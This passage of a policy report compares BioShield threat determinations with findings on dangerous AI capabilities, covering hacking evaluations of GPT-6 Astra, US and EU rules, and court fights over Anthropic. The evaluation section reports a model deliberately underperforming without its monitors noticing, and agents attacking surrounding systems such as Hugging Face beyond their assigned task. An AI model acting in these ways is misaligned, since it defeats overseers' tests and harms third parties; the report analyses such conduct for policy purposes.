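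One test score is seldom enough to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. But a model's training data may include published flaws and attacks that use them. OpenAI therefore built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra scored 39 percent on that version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze.

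Memorization could explain much of the drop from 100 to 39 percent, but the newer flaws may also have been harder. Either way, 39 percent is a high score for attacks this difficult, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws in the process. When security experts also tested it against a well-protected browser and operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. These attacks are probably the best evidence for the rating, because Astra could not have memorized flaws that had not yet been discovered.

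OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after announcing the finding. The company can therefore release a model rated "Critical", but it has to strengthen safeguards during development and before release, and it judges for itself whether it has done enough. OpenAI had delayed parts of the work for several weeks, and it initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

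These were substantial steps, and OpenAI had a financial reason not to take them. But it also set the threshold, chose most of the tests, made the finding and approved the release. An outsider would want someone other than OpenAI to check at least one of those decisions.

### What outside testers found

Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, agreed that criminals using GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the abilities Irregular saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." That seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding, since both conditions for "Critical" require success against well-protected systems.

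The conflict may come partly from differing definitions. OpenAI's experts attacked a hardened browser and operating system, and Irregular may have used a stricter standard for "fully hardened" or given the model different tools. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" does not say how well protected a target has to be, so two honest testers could disagree about whether the same model meets it.

AISI's results from December favor OpenAI. Its new range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security than its earlier ranges. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

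| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate were only 78 percent, it would get a run like that about one time in twenty, so the rate is probably higher. The result is weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI ran the same test on the same network all 12 times.

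AISI concluded that the results supported the "Critical" rating for both models. It had switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The range also had no active defenders, the staff who notice an intruder and respond. Irregular's results suggest that a real company with an alert security team might do better than Zero Energy did, though many companies do not have one. In Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, although Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws.

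GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months when AISI published these results. AISI may have given OpenAI or the British government private advice earlier, but it has no legal power to stop a release. The public had to rely on OpenAI's judgement until December.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main civilian tester of AI models in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish the test results.

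### What the tests leave uncertain

An AI model, unlike an anthrax spore, can perform worse on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when testers told it to hide its abilities, could underperform without its monitors noticing. OpenAI found this only in tests where it had instructed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding does not show that Astra would do so by itself. But it weakens any future finding that a model is below a threshold, since a low score might mean that the model did not try.

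Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally told testers it thought they were testing it. This is a smaller problem for tests of ability than for tests of behavior, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can break into that network, whether or not it detects the test.

OpenAI's own evidence on behavior is an example. Earlier in 2026, agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test to see whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging if it behaves the same way outside the test, but less so if it recognized that it was being tested.

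A high test score may also overstate the danger outside the laboratory. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, practical skill and luck, which a better written plan doesn't supply. Tests can understate the danger too, if criminals spend more money or build better tools than the testers did.

Findings about hacking also go out of date quickly. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded even the faster trend. Doubling every eight months means roughly a threefold increase in a year, and doubling every 4.7 months means almost a sixfold one. Evidence that last year's best model was safe to release is therefore of very little use in judging this year's.

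### The American executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that created the first government threshold. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) calls a model above it a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold using a classified set of tests, after consulting other officials. NIST has a role in the wider program, but the order does not name it among the officials the director must consult on the threshold.

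The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

Crossing the threshold has mild formal consequences. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners." The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the system could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short.

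### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the government used a much stronger power. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

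The government has not published its evidence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details, and officials had described only a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. The risk intelligence company RANE (2026) says that the order reportedly came after Amazon shared a report with the administration, and that the White House was worried about China's access to Mythos 5.

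Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, so its account calls for some caution. But its claim about other models is specific, and anyone with the report and access to those models could check it, while nobody outside government can check the case for the order.

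The dispute was more about safeguards than capability. Anthropic had already said in April that a Mythos-class model was very good at hacking, but it was unclear whether someone could use that ability through the public version. Any safeguard will probably have some gaps, so a government needs to decide how large a gap justifies a recall. Anthropic argued that recalling models over one narrow gap would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. That is probably right if the gap was as small as Anthropic said.

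The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had worked with officials to train a new filter that blocked the reported technique. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 at first returned only for selected American organizations, with the government's approval.

### Is this a licensing system?

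OpenAI was the next company affected. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release less than two weeks later.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing without a law. He writes that the recall of Anthropic's models made the "voluntary" program voluntary in name only, because other companies had seen what could happen to them. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He mainly objects that a president could use the same power to reward friends or punish critics without anyone knowing.

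Conner is a political opponent of the administration, and two episodes are limited evidence. OpenAI might also have agreed to a short delay without any threat. But a company that receives such a request two weeks after a competitor had to shut down its best models can hardly treat it as optional.

In some ways companies are worse off than under a licensing law, which would normally have published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not release it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), a Lawfare article, said in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

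An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not create mandatory licensing without invoking an existing law or getting a new one from Congress. Export controls gave officials a legal basis for the June 12 order, but they are designed to keep technology from foreigners and would be poorly suited to stopping an American from misusing a model.

### The European Union

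The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets out its procedure in public. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning risks of serious, widespread harm that come from the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives

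6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25,

which is just over the line. With 8 trillion tokens the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, just under it, though the two models would probably have very similar abilities.

Computing power is therefore only a rough guide to danger, but a developer can calculate it before training and an official can check it. The law allows for mistakes in both directions. A developer whose model is above the line can argue that it does not present systemic risks. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider test results, the number of users and other evidence of what the model can do.

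The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

A designation by the Commission is a hazard finding, much like a material threat determination, but the law lets developers challenge it. Starting six months after the designation, a developer with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

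## Would a similar determination work for AI models?

A similar determination could work for funding defenses against attacks that AI makes easier, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a company may release a model. Existing law provides funding for only a small part of those defenses. Homeland Security can consider AI when it assesses an agent such as anthrax, but it cannot find that a model is itself a material threat.

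No published work appears to compare material threat determinations with findings about AI capabilities, so the comparison here is this report's own.

### What the statute covers

Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "agents" threaten the population. An AI model is software, so it would not be such an agent, however much it helped a terrorist.

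The spending is limited too, because the Special Reserve Fund can buy only drugs, biological products and medical devices. It could not pay for a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make sarin, or for repairs to a hospital's software after a model finds flaws in it. It probably could not pay for an air sampler in a subway station either, because a sampler does not diagnose or treat anyone. To make a material threat determination for AI models useful, Congress would have to add models to the list of possible threats and also expand what the fund can buy.

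Homeland Security can still take AI into account when it assesses agents. The Secretary must continually assess "current and emerging threats," and a model that made nerve agents much easier to produce would clearly be relevant to assessing them. The health department must also review the stockpile and adequately consider "emerging threats, advanced technologies, and new countermeasures" in that review.

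The Secretary's right to information mainly covers what other federal agencies hold, though. If an AI company has unpublished test results showing that its model can help someone make a weapon, the Secretary might not see them unless the company gives them to the government.

### How AI could change the assessment of an agent

Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office studied this question in a 2024 report to the President, after consulting AI companies, the Energy Department, think tanks and people who evaluate models. The report warned of "malign actors' enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks," according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). The Energy Department was preparing a separate, classified report on AI and nuclear threats.

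FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* lists several reasons for DHS's concern. AI companies took different approaches to safety, and some lacked access to experts on chemical and biological threats. Existing biological and chemical security rules also had known gaps.

The Trump administration has expressed similar worries. It wrote in its 2025 AI Action Plan that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens" (quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*). In September 2026, Homeland Security officials said that emerging technologies were forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). But these officials were also arguing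 for more money, and a general warning is much weaker than a finding about a particular agent.

AI could make an attack considerably more likely without changing anything in a material threat assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small group has a 20 percent chance of obtaining an agent, a 10 percent chance of then producing enough of it, and a 10 percent chance of then spreading it effectively. Its chance of success is

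0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.2 percent.

If an AI model doubles the first two chances but does not help with the third, the result is

0.40 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.8 percent.

The group is now four times as likely to succeed, but a plausible attack would still expose the same number of people. The determination would therefore stay the same, and the health department would calculate that it needed the same number of doses. The terrorism risk assessment would reflect the higher chance of success if its analysts updated their probabilities.

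It is also unclear how much AI helps with the later steps of a biological attack. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that does research for the government, studied how AI tools could help someone create biological agents, but deliberately left out how an attacker would spread or use those agents. Spreading an agent may be the hardest part for a small group, so an estimate based only on the earlier steps could overstate the danger.

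AI could make a bigger difference to agents that are not on the list. With AI, a smaller group might plausibly make an agent that only a large state program could make before, which could justify a new determination. The Secretary has already listed one modified agent, multidrug-resistant anthrax, without any public sign that terrorists had it. Some entries, such as nerve agents, cover a whole class. A dangerous variant designed with AI could therefore get its own entry or fall under an existing one.

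An agent that nobody has thought of is a harder problem, since the Secretary cannot name it. Detecting attacks raises a similar problem. In an announcement reproduced in Newsroom America's *DHS S&amp;T Names Eight Finalists* (2026), Homeland Security said that traditional detection methods are insufficient when people can engineer biological threats computationally. Many of those methods look for known organisms, so they can miss one that is not in the reference library. Drug companies face an even harder problem, because they can hardly test a treatment for a disease that does not exist yet.

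### How the two kinds of finding compare

| | Material threat determination | AI capability finding |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An agent, whose basic properties usually change slowly | A product that its developer can retrain, restrict or replace |
| Main evidence | Intelligence, laboratory work and a model of an attack | Tests of the AI model, often with its safeguards off |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security | Usually the developer, sometimes a government |
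| Secrecy | Classified assessments, but most or all of the names are public | Developers publish many results, while the US government keeps its own threshold tests secret |
| Useful life | Often decades | Often months |
| Direct consequence | The government may buy medicines | The developer adds safeguards, limits access or withdraws the model |

Capability findings rest on better evidence than material threat determinations in one respect. Testers can give a model the same task a hundred times and count its successes, but nobody can release anthrax in a city to check a casualty estimate. Like a material threat assessment, however, a model test does not measure how likely anyone is to cause the harm.

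A developer also has a commercial interest in the models it assesses, whereas the Homeland Security Secretary has no such interest in anthrax. The Secretary could still exaggerate a threat to win a larger budget or avoid blame, so moving the decision from a company to an official would replace one set of incentives with another.

Findings about AI models go out of date much faster than material threat determinations. Even at the slower of AISI's two estimates, models' hacking abilities would increase about 180-fold in five years. A review every five years would be a reasonable improvement for the determination on plague but almost useless for a finding about a particular AI model.

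### Why the consequence matters most

A material threat determination allows the government to fund defenses and doesn't restrict anyone. Companies can ignore it, and vaccine makers may welcome it. Most findings about dangerous AI capabilities restrict a product or require its maker to do something, so a mistaken finding does more harm and the government should need stronger evidence to make one.

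Suppose that responding to a threat would prevent $50 billion of harm if the threat is real and would achieve nothing if it is not. If the response is to buy $200 million of medicine, it is worthwhile on average when the chance that the threat is real is above

$200 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.4 percent.

If withdrawing a model would cost the developer and its customers $2 billion, the chance has to be above 4 percent to justify it. An official who thought the chance was 1 percent should buy the medicine but leave the model on sale. "This is a material threat" would be an adequate summary for deciding whether to buy the medicine, but a very poor one for deciding whether to withdraw the model.

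Adding a filter to a model, on the other hand, may cost much less than a large vaccine order, and if so, fairly weak evidence would justify it. An official needs to know how much the response costs and who pays for it, and a finding of danger alone doesn't include either.

American policy on pathogens already separates buying countermeasures from restricting access. A separate federal program, with its own list, restricts which laboratories can hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Homeland Security Secretary can therefore make a determination to support a vaccine purchase without also deciding whether a university must secure its samples. For AI, the finding and the restriction often come together, as they did in the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

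### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A security finding that burdens a company can end up in court, as happened in a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. In March 2026 the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The comparison is imperfect because the designation concerned whether the military could rely on the company, not whether its model, Claude, had dangerous abilities. But it is one of the few recent cases in which courts have examined a national security finding about an AI developer.

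According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Department of War wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's terms or be designated a risk.

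He also warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it had signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. It had no record of any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

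The department used two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled the designation under the first law unlawful. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticizing them and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

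The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under that law on September 25 by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers the risk that anyone, even with good motives, may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely, but it shaped how each new version behaved, and the military would need new versions.

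Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on how customers could use its product. She warned that the majority's reading would let the Secretary threaten the same designation against Anthropic's replacement if it rejected his terms.

The two rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the first law, which defines supply chain risk more narrowly. But the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that it had retaliated for speech, while the appeals court found that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term.

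People outside the case also disagree. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals case. CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, takes the opposite side, objecting in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widened what can count as a risk and left contractors less certain about where they stand.

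The military should not have to depend on a supplier it does not trust, and Lin agreed that the military could choose another. But labeling a supplier a security risk goes much further than ending its contract, and the government needs much better evidence to do so.

One lesson of this case for an AI determination is that vague wording becomes much more dangerous when a finding carries a penalty. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic says the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The test for a material threat, "sufficient to affect national security," is at least as vague as the words in dispute here. It has caused little trouble partly because nobody loses a contract when the government finds that a threat such as smallpox meets it.

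Findings that impose a burden also have an advantage, because they give somebody a reason to check the evidence. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) reports that the 2018 law gave Anthropic 60 days to ask for court review. The company did so on March 9, six days after the formal designation. The lawsuits exposed the four-page memorandum and clarified how far the ban reached. Hegseth had announced that defense contractors could do no business with Anthropic, but government lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War "Supply Chain Risk" Designation*.

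A material threat determination could rest on an equally thin record, and the public would probably never find out, since no company has much reason to sue over the determination.

Court review is slow, however. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to the company against interfering with military purchasing during a war. On November 20, more than eight months after the designation, the request for a rehearing was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that the full court would probably take the case. A developer might release several new models in eight months, so a court could easily take longer to review a finding about one model than the company spends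 selling it.

### The case for an AI determination

A law modeled on BioShield would give an official a permanent duty to look for dangerous abilities in AI models. The 2026 executive order covers only hacking, and a later president could revoke it. The law would also require the official to keep assessing whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, even when the subject was politically inconvenient.

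Separating the finding from the response could also make officials more honest about what they find. If they had to recall a model as soon as they called it dangerous, they might avoid saying so until they were certain, or be tempted to call it dangerous to gain leverage over its maker. Under an AI version of BioShield's split between two departments, one agency could report that models can now help a novice make a nerve agent, and another could decide whether the best response is an antidote, a restriction on chemical sales or a rule for developers.

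The strongest argument for copying BioShield is probably its funding. In 2026, Homeland Security announced a prize challenge worth nearly $1 million in total for algorithms that can detect unknown biological threats. Newsroom America reports that each of the eight first-stage finalists will receive up to $10,000. BioShield received $850 million the same year. The department has promised larger investments in detection, but companies could plan around that promise more easily if it were backed by an official finding with a dedicated fund.

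The case for a guaranteed buyer is stronger for some defenses than for others. Banks and technology companies already spend heavily on cybersecurity, so the government does not need to create that market as it did for smallpox vaccine. But a small water utility may be unable to pay for better security, and volunteers maintain some of the free software that large companies depend on. Hardly anyone except a government would buy a network of detectors for engineered pathogens.

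With money already set aside, the government could start buying defenses without waiting for Congress to react to a disaster. Those defenses might still not be ready in time, as the long wait for Ebola products showed.

### What could go wrong

The most obvious problem is speed. VaxGen's failed anthrax vaccine showed how long developing a countermeasure can take even when the target is known. An AI developer can release several models while a drug company is still preparing its first human trial. If the government bought a defense against one model's abilities, criminals would probably have moved to a better model before the defense arrived.

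A finding would stay useful for longer if it were about an ability instead of a particular model. "Claude Opus 4 may help people plan a biological attack" becomes less useful as soon as that model's successor appears, whereas "Widely available AI models can help people plan a biological attack" could stay true for decades. This is particularly so once a developer has published the weights of such a model, because nobody can recall all the copies. A finding about an ability would also be closer to a material threat determination, which covers anthrax in general and not one terrorist's supply of it.

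The developer's control over the evidence is a harder problem. Government scientists can grow anthrax in their own laboratory, but to test an unreleased AI model they need access from the company that made it, which also knows best how to get the model to perform well. A Secretary who relied on voluntary access might learn the least about the most careless developers. There is a good case for Congress to require access, but the system would then impose a restriction on companies, which it otherwise would not.

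For some dangers, there may also be no countermeasure to buy. The government can stockpile antidotes to a nerve agent whether or not an AI model helped make it, but no comparable product exists for a model that hides its abilities from testers. The useful responses to such a model are research, better monitoring and perhaps a delay in release. A fund designed to buy finished products could push officials toward dangers that those products can address, much as the first BioShield purchases favored threats for which medicines were already well advanced.

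Finally, officials might never lift the finding, since they would have as little reason to risk taking a model off a list as they have with an agent. An outdated determination about an agent mostly wastes money, but an outdated restriction on a model could keep a company from selling it even when it was weaker than everything competitors offered. A fixed threshold would also eventually cover nearly every new model.

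An expiry date for each finding would help, and how long a finding should last depends on what it leads to. A restriction on one model might lapse after six months unless officials published new evidence for it. A finding that supports purchases would need to last much longer, for the sake of companies developing the products.

### What others have proposed

Several published proposals cover parts of this idea. In its 2024 report, Homeland Security recommended that the government create standards for testing language models, including thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses." FedScoop noted that it was unclear what this would entail. A threshold for single responses could also miss a model that gives someone 50 harmless-looking answers that are dangerous together.

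Another, more practical recommendation from the department was to teach evaluators who pass a background check or hold a security clearance to recognize specific high-risk materials and methods of spreading them. A tester without that knowledge may not be able to tell whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would work. The department also suggested keeping sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to a pathogen's ability to cause disease, out of public databases that developers might use to train models.

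MITRE proposed indicators that the government could use to identify new biological threats from AI tools. Indicators like these could trigger a fresh assessment of an agent before anyone had used AI in an attack. But MITRE also called the combination of AI and biotechnology "inherently unpredictable," and indicators can only detect developments that somebody thought to watch for.

Other proposals concentrate on defense. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that AI and cheaper biotechnology are giving new actors capabilities that only state programs used to have. Their plan includes oversight of AI models, but much of it concerns detecting outbreaks, tracing attackers and preparing the country to respond. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves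 at least as much attention as the threat it poses.

OODAloop's *Biological Smoke Detectors* criticizes restricting models and argues for building detection systems instead. It points out that knowing a pathogen's genome does not make someone able to produce the pathogen, just as reading about a liver transplant does not make someone a surgeon. An attacker also needs practical skill, equipment and materials, and trying to buy the equipment or materials can reveal the attacker.

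That is a good reason not to panic over a model that repeats what is in a textbook. It is less reassuring about a model that can help the reader work through mistakes, because some of the practical skill is knowing what to do when an experiment fails. The two approaches can also be used together. A filter on a model costs little and works before an attack, while a detector may still work if the attacker never used AI.

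The U.S. Army's *The Known Unknowns* offers the most direct alternative to a list of agents, which is to invest in "platforms," meaning technologies, facilities and skills that scientists can quickly adapt to a new threat. It compares platforms to a truck chassis that can carry different containers. For example, a laboratory that is good at making antibodies could start work on an unfamiliar virus without first building everything from scratch.

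A platform for quickly developing countermeasures would suit threats that AI might help someone design, because the government would not have to guess the agent in advance. It would fit awkwardly into BioShield, which buys particular products against listed agents. It would also be harder to audit, because an inspector can count doses of anthrax vaccine, but the only convincing way to check a platform is to give its scientists an unfamiliar pathogen and measure how long they take to produce a countermeasure that works.
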